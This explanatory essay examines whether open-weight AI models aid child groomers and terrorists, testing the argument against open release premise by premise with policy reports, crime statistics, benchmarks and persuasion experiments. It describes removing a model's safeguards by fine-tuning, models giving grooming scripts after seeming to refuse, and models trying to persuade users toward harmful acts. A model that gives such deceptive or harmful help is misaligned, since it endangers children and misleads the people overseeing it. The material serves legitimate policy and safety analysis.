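# Child abusers, terrorists and open AI models: the misuse scenarios and the evidence for them

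## The two scenarios and the argument built on them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download it, run it in private and alter it. Governments, companies and researchers have argued for years over whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable language models, and opponents of publication often cite two examples. In one, an adult who wants to sexually abuse a child uses a model to write messages that will win the child's trust. In the other, a terrorist uses a model to get advice on planning an attack.

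Either offender would meet some resistance from a commercial chatbot. Its developer has trained it to refuse, and the company running it can notice the request and close the account. A downloaded copy runs on the offender's own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used or withdraw it. The argument concludes that developers should not release the weights of their best models. Reaching that conclusion from the two examples requires several further steps, and in 2024 a House of Lords committee took the examples seriously but rejected the conclusion.

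### Terms

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source". In science and software, open source traditionally means that the makers publish their code, data and methods. Few developers of advanced AI do this. Many of the releases they call open include the weights but not the training data. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can run it and change it, which is what matters for misuse. Other writers use different terms for roughly the same thing. The Lords committee chose "open access", President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to "widely available" weights, and one critic prefers "unsecured".

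People can use a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, only through a website, app or other service whose operator can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Closed models are still the strongest. They held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in October 2026, with open models a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whoever makes it and however they release it.

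Safeguards on AI models include refusals, which developers train into the model, and measures taken by the operator, who adds filters, monitors what people ask and bans accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained refusals are included, but the operator's measures are not, because they are part of the service. Safeguards are imperfect even on a closed service. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that some harmful requests get through while some innocuous ones are refused, and that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence and to generate sexual images of children.

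Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions about its products. Someone else can use the same process to remove the model's trained refusals, producing a stripped model.

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is images, video or other content showing the sexual abuse of children, including content made by AI. The two crimes reinforce each other, since an offender can use images to coerce a child, but they involve different AI tools. A groomer could use a language model to write messages, while an image generator is used to make pictures. Evidence about one tool does not necessarily apply to the other, and the published debate has mostly been about pictures.

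### The scenarios in British policy

Earlier versions of both scenarios appear in official British sources, though not in quite the form that opponents of open release now give them. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, an assessment that drew on intelligence as well as research. It covered about the next 18 months and judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some risks.

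The drafters expected offenders to adopt the technology at about the same pace as everyone else. They judged it highly likely (80–90% on their scale) that criminal use would accelerate offences ranging from scams and ransomware to child sexual abuse images. They were vaguer about terrorism and gave no probability, writing that generative AI "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities" in propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. But they judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (95–100%) remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. They later qualified this slightly, noting that other barriers to building weapons, such as acquiring components and gaining hands-on knowledge, had been falling and that AI could hasten the fall.

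Annex B has a separate paragraph on open models. The drafters expected these models to improve but to stay behind the leading commercial models until 2025, and thought that those without effective safeguards had security implications worldwide. They did not connect this paragraph to the ones on abuse images and attack planning, mention grooming, or recommend anything about the release of weights.

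Four months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) listed both terrorism and synthetic CSAM as near-term security risks, along with cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee, whose inquiry had 41 expert witnesses, expected impacts between "minor" and "moderate" on the scale of the government's National Risk Register, where minor means one to eight deaths and moderate means 41 to 200. It treated catastrophic risks, such as the release of a biological agent, separately and thought them unlikely within three years.

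For terrorism, the committee relied on Europol, the EU's police agency, which had found language models useful to terrorists. The committee mentioned translated propaganda and "instructions for committing acts of terror", and thought people might in future fine-tune openly available models on archives of propaganda and instruction manuals. In a loosely similar case, after someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model, users reportedly took two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech, and they evaded take-down notices. For scale, the committee noted that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. Its reasonable worst case was a rise in attacks, either attributable to machine-written propaganda or made possible by machine-written instructions for building weapons.

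The evidence on child abuse concerned image generators. The committee cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse material from the internet, on legal software that offenders can download and use offline "with no opportunity for detection". In this passage, the committee mentioned grooming only as a knock-on effect, reasoning that with more abuse imagery in circulation, "opportunities to groom and coerce vulnerable individuals will grow". It did not mention language models writing grooming messages.

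The witnesses disagreed about openness. Google DeepMind told the committee that people can circumvent any safeguards once a model is openly available, and that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, spoke in favour of transparency and improvements made by the wider community. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible, said of open models that if one could freeze them in their current state "we would be very much in favour of it", but he worried about the next generation. The committee also noted that closed models can leak through hacking, espionage or a disgruntled employee.

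The committee concluded that highly capable open models pose a "credible security risk", but that banning them entirely "would be disproportionate and likely ineffective". It wanted the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to find ways of tracking models after release and to standardise what developers document. It also asked the institute to review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. That last request falls well short of a ban but leaves room for withholding some weights.

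Baroness Stowell, who chaired the inquiry, took the same position when peers debated the report that November. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), she named "the creation of child sexual abuse materials and terrorism instructions" among the serious risks. She later told ministers they "must avoid policies that limit open-source AI development".

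### The case against open release, as published

*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023), written by a former Meta employee with students at the University of California, Berkeley, gives one of the most detailed versions of the opposite case. It argues that open-weight models are the better choice for bad actors in almost all cases. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on the offender's own hardware or limit how much it produces. Users can remove its safety features and then fine-tune it to be better at the abuse they intend. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it cannot recall the copies, which makes release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society".

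Harris's essay discusses child abusers and terrorists separately. He writes that individuals with limited technical skill can already do significant harm, and that "perhaps the most notable example" is the production of CSAM and of intimate images without consent. He later includes terrorist organisations among "sophisticated threat actors", along with armies, intelligence agencies and crime syndicates. His own evidence on attack advice is an anecdote about a student who took 15 minutes to install a model stripped of its safeguards on a laptop, then asked it how to build a bomb and how to kill the most people with a given sum of money. Harris calls the answers "compelling, if not fully coherent". The anecdote shows how easily the student got answers, but not whether they were correct or went beyond what a search engine would have found.

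Harris repeated the case in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2024), warning that "unsecured AI poses an enormous risk that we are not yet able to contain".

*Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) covers the terrorist scenario but not child abuse. It is a commentary in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank on defence and security. It describes models stripped of their safeguards as "force multipliers for threat actors" because they can give people with minimal expertise tailored guidance on writing malware or carrying out sophisticated extremist activity, which once required detailed technical knowledge. It reports that people had downloaded such models millions of times, and that there is often no way to tell whether a given copy is being used by a researcher or an extremist. The commentary cites no case in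 which an attacker used one of these models, so its claim about novices remains a prediction.

By 2026 the subject had reached the United Nations. In September FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, held an event alongside the General Assembly for UN officials, developers and counterterrorism experts. In its summary, *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), it stated that terrorists are increasingly using language models to scale up weapons development and attack planning. In November the UN's disarmament research institute published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), on the use of open models by malicious non-state actors. Lopez Conte complained that policy has not kept pace.

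Some of this literature concerns much larger attacks than the one in the scenario. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Using a chatbot to plan a shooting or a bombing takes very different skills and materials from using one to make a pathogen, and the possible death tolls differ by orders of magnitude. Writers on open models often switch between the two kinds of attack, so a reader has to check which kind each piece of evidence concerns.

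The scenario of a groomer using a language model is harder to find in these texts than the terrorist scenario. Harris, the Lords and Annex B all rely mainly or wholly on images to make their point about child abuse. Given how well language models write, it is reasonable to conjecture that the point extends to written messages, but this needs its own evidence.

### Withholding weights and setting conditions

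Outright calls to ban open models are rare. In a personal essay, *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, Lanzos (2026) writes that open models "should be banned and heavily regulated" and cites criminals, hackers, dictators and terrorists. The essay is weak evidence of informed opinion, and its title mentions only regulation.

Most of the others would set conditions. The Strategist's author accepts that nobody can recall models already in circulation, but wants policy, regulation or community norms to make them harder to get. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may open a model once there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, but not if there are credible threats of misuse. The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which points out that the decision currently rests solely on developers'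 judgment, with no shared standards to guide it. *Beyond the Binary* singles out the dangers of new pathogens and automated cyberattacks, not grooming or conventional attacks.

The two camps began quarrelling publicly in July 2026. A new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot had come close to the best American ones, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises the industry's reply, a letter signed by 235 companies. The signatories argued, among other things, that closed models are not inherently safe, since they too can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect.

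Anthropic, which makes Claude and has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered his critics in the post *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), which states that the company "has never advocated for a ban" and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He does not accept that broad access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he would make this testing mandatory for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed.

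Not everyone accepts the distinction. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Whatever Anthropic's motives, the general suspicion has some merit, because a condition that no open-weight model can meet amounts to a ban.

Harris's proposal shows how this can happen. He does not oppose open release in principle. He favours different rules for different levels of risk, and would apply nearly all of them to closed models too. But he would pause every new open release until removing the safety features costs an offender nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. By his own figures, training a highly capable model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while his student had a model running without its safety features in 15 minutes, so in 2023 his condition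 amounted to withholding new models from open release.

A third attitude is to wait. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig says that current models are unlikely to pose a significant risk but that future ones might. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position and would not spend political capital on an immediate ban. It is mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and it expects closed models' lead of about six months to give some warning of danger. Neither consideration is very relevant to the two scenarios, which involve ordinary criminals and models that already exist.

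### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Put together from what they have published, it runs as follows:

1. A capable model gives practical help to child abusers and terrorists.
2. That help exceeds what they could get anyway.
3. Publishing a model's weights removes its safeguards for good.
4. Withholding the weights would deny abusers and terrorists much of the help.
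5. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost.

*Conclusion:* developers should not publish the weights of frontier models.

The argument needs all five premises, so an opponent has to refute only one. People who would set conditions can accept the first three and still doubt that the fourth or fifth holds for every frontier model. The Lords committee's phrase "likely ineffective" contradicts premise 4, and its word "disproportionate" contradicts premise 5.

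Premise 1 makes two claims, one about abusers and one about terrorists, and either could be true without the other. The word "practical" also matters, because a model that answers a forbidden question has failed to refuse but has helped nobody if its answer is wrong or too general to act on. The evidence on abusers is in "Grooming messages written by a language model" and "Abuse images made with open image models". The evidence on terrorists is in "Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks", which also covers the warnings of the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, and "Attacks and plots in which a chatbot was used".

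Premise 2 requires comparing what people can do with a model to what they can already do without it. Researchers call the difference the model's uplift, and the extra risk from releasing it openly its marginal risk. Marginal risk is central to a paper in *Science* by a team including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, which he discussed with Tech Brew (2024). Offenders can already learn from search engines, manuals and other offenders, and the section "How much a model adds to what an abuser or attacker could do anyway" covers what a model adds beyond these sources.

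Premise 3 combines two claims, that people can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can restore them on copies already downloaded. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, found that the mitigations developers use on closed models do not work reliably once the weights are widely available. It left open whether weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release might work better. The premise also implicitly compares open models with closed ones, because publication can only remove protection that a closed model provides. The section "What is lost when a model's weights are published" discusses these points.

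Premise 4 is easy to confuse with premise 2. Language models might give an offender a great deal of help that no search engine could, which would make premise 2 true. But the offender might still lose almost nothing when one developer withholds one model, because other models would work as well. Premise 4 therefore depends on what people have already downloaded, what developers in other countries will publish, and how often the safeguards on closed models fail. It also depends on whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights, a question Meyers (2026) raises in *Where the Weight Lies*. The section "Whether withholding frontier models would deny the help" covers these points.

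Premise 5 compares crimes against particular people, some of them children, with benefits of a very different kind: cheaper and more adaptable software, research that needs access to a model's internals, and a check on the power of a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. The result of the comparison depends heavily on how much of the harm remains after the first four premises are tested, so "Weighing the harm against the value of open models" follows the sections that test them.

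## Grooming messages written by a language model

Premise 1, applied to child abuse, is that a capable language model gives practical help to an adult trying to win a child's trust. Francis gives a popular version of this claim in *How predators are using AI in gaming chatrooms to target children*, an article for the Breck Foundation, a British charity. He writes that AI can produce a script tailored to a particular child in seconds, talk to dozens of children at once and pass for another child. The Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale*, an article on organised crime, describes offenders automating grooming across languages and treats open models as a greater challenge than commercial ones.

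The scenario makes three claims, and each would need its own kind of evidence:

1. Messages written by a model win a child's trust more often than the offender's own. Chat logs from prosecutions could confirm this, if they showed that a model drafted the messages and that children responded to them more readily.
2. An offender can groom more children at once, because software keeps the conversations going. A seized computer running such conversations would confirm it.
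3. A model makes a false age or a foreign language convincing. One well-documented case would show that this happens, though not how often.

Researchers can't test grooming messages by sending them to children, so the evidence has to come from recorded crimes, tests of what models will write, and experiments on adults.

### Two other problems with chatbots

People writing about AI and child abuse often confuse the grooming scenario with two other problems. Some adults act out abuse with a chatbot that plays a child, and some companion chatbots become sexual with users who are children. Both problems are serious, but neither involves an offender using a model to reach a real child.

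The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts found companion chatbots modelled on children, which encourage users to act out specific kinds of abuse. Over two months in 2025, the analysts dealt with 17 reports of AI-made abuse images on one chatbot site, most of them showing girls aged 11 to 13. The charity's remit is visual material, and the law did not allow it to test whether the chatbots had made the pictures. It is concerned that the conversations normalise abuse and give offenders an outlet.

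The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some role-play services that combine a simulated child with image generation also give users guidance on grooming. That would be practical help of the kind premise 1 describes. The charity does not report how often this happens, whether the guidance is any good or whether anyone has acted on it.

As for child users, the charity cites a tester who posed as a 15-year-old girl. A companion chatbot flattered her, called her mature for her age and asked about her sexual experience. The charity compares this to grooming and worries that it could leave children more vulnerable to an actual groomer. But nobody is using the chatbot to groom a child here. The fault is in the product, and the company running the service can fix it or a regulator can force it to. Open weights matter only insofar as companies build such services on them.

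### The figure of 3,000 reports

As evidence for this scenario, Francis writes that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counted 3,000 reports in 2025 of "AI being used to groom children through chat". NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. The CyberTipline received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI that year, which NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down as follows.

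| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and adding text prompts | over 30,000 |
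| CSAM that other companies had found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other forms of AI use in child sexual exploitation, "such as chat-based exploitation" | over 3,000 |

Francis's 3,000 is the last row, a residual category for which NCMEC gives chat as an example. The number of reports about chat could be close to 3,000 or far below it. The term "chat-based exploitation" also leaves unclear who was chatting with whom. It would seem to cover an adult acting out abuse with a chatbot, which the chatbot's operator is well placed to notice and report. Francis also quotes NCMEC's warning that AI can "simulate the experience of an explicit chat with a child", which describes role-play rather than grooming.

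His article also places the 3,000 in chatrooms like those on Roblox and Fortnite, a detail that is not in NCMEC's breakdown. Readers who check the number may be confused further because NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives "more than 3,000" as the number of reports of something else, sadistic online exploitation, in which violent groups or individuals push vulnerable children to harm themselves and others.

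Even on Francis's reading, the number would be small beside the crime as a whole. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, a broad category for people who contact a child online intending a sexual offence. That is about 470 for every report in the residual AI category. Enticement reports rose by 158% in a year, but it's unclear how much of the rise reflects more grooming, with or without AI. NCMEC says the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that newly required companies to report enticement, influenced the figures.

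The 3,000 could also be far too low. US companies have to report what they become aware of on their own platforms and servers, but no company sees what an offender does with an open-weight model on his own computer. If he pastes the model's message into a chat app, the app's operator might report him for enticement but probably couldn't tell that a model wrote it. The case would then be counted in the 1.4 million but not in the 3,000. So the lower figure is close to useless for judging the danger that opponents of open release have in mind, and would be even if it were zero.

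### What police bodies have recorded

Police forces seize devices, so they should have a better view of private use, but their published assessments contain very little on text. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's assessment of cybercrime, says in one clause that AI tools are helping offenders improve "the quality of their grooming techniques". It gives no case or count, and the rest of the passage concerns images. The clause may rest on investigations that Europol can't describe in public, but readers can't tell whether it does.

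Europol explains in the same chapter why such evidence would be hard to collect. Offenders increasingly groom children on end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, where the operator can't read the messages and police struggle to obtain them.

According to *Online Harms*, part of the British National Crime Agency's assessment of serious and organised crime, the agency's child protection centre received about 500 reports a month over the last three quarters of 2025, a rise of 50%. The agency attributes the rise mainly to financial extortion and grooming, and does not blame AI for it. The passages on AI deal with abuse images, forged documents, malware, fraud and translation. The agency judges that AI translation is lowering language barriers and giving offenders more potential victims, though the examples it develops are about fraud.

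The agency describes one case that is directly relevant to this scenario. Robert Chown, a 49-year-old IT worker in London, posed online as a teenage boy and targeted thousands of children around the world, some as young as six. Investigators found 204 entries in an online translation service, which he had used to translate sexual instructions from English into Russian and Polish. A court sentenced him to 25 years, seven of them on licence.

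Machine translation helped Chown, and a language model translates at least as well, so the case supports the claim about foreign languages. It fits the rest of the scenario less well, because the National Crime Agency mentions no chatbot, yet Chown still lied about his age and targeted thousands of people. The discussion of premise 2 considers what a model would have added.

Internet Watch Foundation analysts found offenders on dark-web forums discussing how chatbots had helped them set up image generators. This is the clearest example in these reports of a language model giving practical help to people who abuse children, but the chatbots were closed models and the help was technical advice about making pictures.

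None of these organisations describes a case in which a model wrote messages to a real child. Court records may contain some, since annual assessments leave out most individual cases. But premise 1 has little direct support in published sources where grooming is concerned, and much of the evidence people cite for it concerns images or role-play.

### Whether models will write such messages

Researchers can test what a model will write without any child receiving the result. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 prompts that stop short of explicit abuse. Eight of its twelve categories cover people who want to exploit a child, for instance by impersonating someone the child trusts, and the other four cover children using a chatbot. Language models wrote the prompts, and a practitioner at a US children's advocacy centre then checked whether a real perpetrator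 might plausibly have written the relevant ones.

Of the seven models tested, Claude Fable 5 gave an unacceptable answer to 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58%. GPT-5.5 did better overall than GPT-5.4 but failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and child exploitation. Kimi K2, the open-weight model in the group, was tested with its trained refusals intact and failed on over 30% of all prompts, about as often as the closed models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1.

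Most of the bad answers in the grooming and predation category contained something a person could use, such as a script. Others showed hedged compliance, where the model gave a warning or appeared to refuse, then supplied what the user asked for. One of the three prompts that every model failed was about grooming.

Three language models graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (explicit instructions), and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues say they measure how often a model fails, not how badly, so a failure rate of 47% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 writes effective grooming messages half the time. The grading may also be biased, because Claude Opus 4.6 contributed 70% of the score and the Claude models did well. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgments, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out. Each test was also a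 single request, whereas grooming usually takes many exchanges.

FAR.AI tested willingness differently in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). It instructed models to persuade a user of a statement, while a second model played the user and a third judged whether the first had tried. The 600 topics ranged from cake being better than pie to abducting people for ransom. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics.

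*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. On the harmful topics, which include child sexual abuse, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can evidently train this behaviour out of a model, but a new version can also comply more often than the one before it.

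The test has a flaw as evidence for the grooming scenario. In its published examples on child abuse, the model was trying to talk an adult into abusing a child. This is incitement, and it shows little about how well or how willingly a model would write to the child. The test also counted only attempts at persuasion and involved no human listener.

Both sets of results matter most for offenders who use a commercial service or an unaltered open model. A model stripped of its safeguards refuses few requests, so the risk it adds depends mainly on whether its messages work.

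### Whether the messages would work

The largest relevant experiment tested persuasion on politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 text conversations in which a model or a person tried to persuade a paid volunteer. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional fundraisers. In most conversations the subject was a British policy question, and volunteers rated their agreement before and after.

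Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people moved the volunteers' agreement by 4.7 percentage points and the debaters moved it by 8.3. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a final experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the models' persuasive advantage over human debaters came from volume. The models averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it would be. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the model to human length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared.

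A groomer posing as a child would have to accept the same limits, because a supposed 13-year-old who replies within a second, at length and with statistics, would not fool anyone for long. Grooming depends far more on attention and secrecy than on facts, so the quality that made the models exceptional in this experiment would be of little use to a groomer.

That doesn't refute the claim about better messages, however. The slowed-down model was still as persuasive as coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as much as ordinary people did. Most offenders are presumably closer in skill to ordinary people than to world-champion debaters. If the result applies to grooming at all, a mediocre groomer would gain more from a model than a skilled one would.

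The models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is less reassuring for grooming than for politics, because a groomer keeps up the contact and needs compliance only at particular moments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a far weaker effect in more natural conditions. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation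 at the end, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert version failed largely because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it. A groomer chooses whom to contact and can steer the conversation wherever he likes, so the experiment offers little reassurance about grooming. It does show that measuring persuasion only among people who have already agreed to talk can be misleading, since an offender has to get a reply from a child before his eloquence can have any effect.

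Romance scams are the closest available parallel to grooming, since the scammer spends weeks building trust under a false identity before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 22 adults, who believed they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, one a person and the other a language model running in software that made it text like a human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

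Participants trusted the model more than the human partner, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. They also seem to have enjoyed the model's messages. They sent it 70–80% of all the messages they wrote, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

With 22 people, those percentages come to about ten people against four. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training, chatted as part of their regular work and lacked a real scammer's experience, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The human and model partners also recommended different apps on different pretexts. The volunteers had promised to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which removes the hardest part of a scam, getting a stranger to keep answering. The experiment makes it credible that a model can hold a false identity for a week and gain someone's trust, but it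 doesn't show that models are two and a half times as good at this as criminals.

The same team interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT, a closed model, every day. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several victims talking at once.

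These interviews are the best evidence that language models help people who deceive victims over a long period, and they closely match the grooming scenario. But none of the interviewees reported that the trust-building stage was fully automated. Insiders explained that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and the gangs left the final stage, taking the victims' money, to experienced staff.

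### From adults to children

Children may be easier to deceive than the adults in these experiments. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that children are worse at noticing manipulation, especially when it builds gradually, and quicker to trust a responsive chatbot. A child may also have no reason to doubt that a friendly stranger on a gaming platform is 13.

But the outcomes in the experiments differ greatly from what a groomer seeks. Changing one's mind about basic income requires no sacrifice, the donations came out of a £1 bonus, and the app was harmless. A groomer wants a child to send a sexual image, keep a secret or come to a meeting, and the child may resist any of these out of fear or embarrassment. The size of an effect on small requests does not reliably predict its size on these.

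It is also unclear whether the quality of their messages limits offenders. Grooming is already common, with about one child in five in Western Europe reporting online solicitation or grooming before the age of 18, according to Missing Children Europe's *New report exposes link between online grooming, sexual exploitation and child disappearances*. If clumsy messages succeed often enough, offenders would gain less from better writing than from extra time, and the more worrying claim is that a model would let them groom more victims at once.

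Automation's appeal to offenders probably depends on their motive. Someone with a sexual interest in children may want to conduct the conversation himself. In financial extortion, the offender, often using a fake account, persuades a teenager to send a nude image and then immediately demands money. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of this a day in 2025, up 37% on the year before. The National Crime Agency thinks it highly unlikely that sexual interest drives those who target children in this way. Like the romance scammers, these offenders want money from as many people as possible, and they need a victim's trust only briefly. If language models do multiply the number of victims, they will most likely do so through this kind of extortion, although it differs somewhat from the patient grooming in the original scenario.

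For grooming, premise 1 is plausible but weakly supported. A model would almost certainly help offenders with translation. Judging by what scammers already do, it would probably also help them with false identities and with sending more messages. On present evidence, it is only a reasonable guess that a model's messages would win over children whom an offender's own would not.

### Detecting and preventing grooming

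Researchers also use language models to counter grooming. *StagePilot* (2026), which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, simulates long grooming dialogues stage by stage. It draws on earlier studies that generated realistic dialogue to make young people more aware of grooming, and on others that tried to detect adults posing as children. A simulator needs a model that will write the groomer's lines, so refusals that protect children from offenders can also hinder efforts to teach children to recognise grooming.

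Detecting grooming in text is harder than detecting known images. NCMEC distributes digital fingerprints of abuse images, 12.1 million of them by the end of 2025, which companies' software uses to recognise copies. A newly written message has no fingerprint on file, so software has to interpret the conversation, and the early part of a grooming conversation can look like ordinary friendliness. Gressel and colleagues found this problem with romance scams. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the conversations, in which each message was innocuous on its own.

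In *CAREBench*, a panel of three models agreed with parents about which answers were acceptable about as well as parents agreed with one another. The panel's agreement with parents scored 0.55 and the parents' agreement with one another scored 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is somewhat encouraging, but the panel judged single answers from chatbots, which is much easier than picking out one predatory conversation among millions of innocent ones between people.

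A good detector would still need access to the messages. Encryption hides many of them from the companies that carry them. Missing Children Europe also points out that since 3 April 2026 online services in the EU have had no legal basis for voluntarily detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse content. Software on the child's phone could read an encrypted chat, but the child would lose some privacy.

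## Abuse images made with open image models

Premise 1 is certainly true for images. Offenders use open image models to make CSAM and discuss it on their own forums, and investigators have seen the images. But the totals are smaller than the headlines suggest, and some of what makes image models so useful to offenders doesn't apply to text.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large mainly because there were so few videos in 2024, but the change is real. The first fully synthetic video analysts saw, in early 2024, was a choppy series of stills, but by the end of 2025 realistic videos were common.

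AI-made material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The table gives counts of stills, videos and reports, and a single report can contain many images. The count of stills comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the count of videos from its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The number of AI reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the total number of reports from IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

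| | AI-made, 2024 | AI-made, 2025 | All confirmed, 2025 | AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1.0% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |
| Reports | 193 | 491 | 311,610 | 0.2% |

The 2024 figure for stills is inferred from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which puts the 8,029 at 14% above the previous year's total. That total must therefore have been about 7,000, nearly all of it stills. So stills apparently fell by about a third in the year that videos increased sharply. Analysts then found 6,310 stills in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026).

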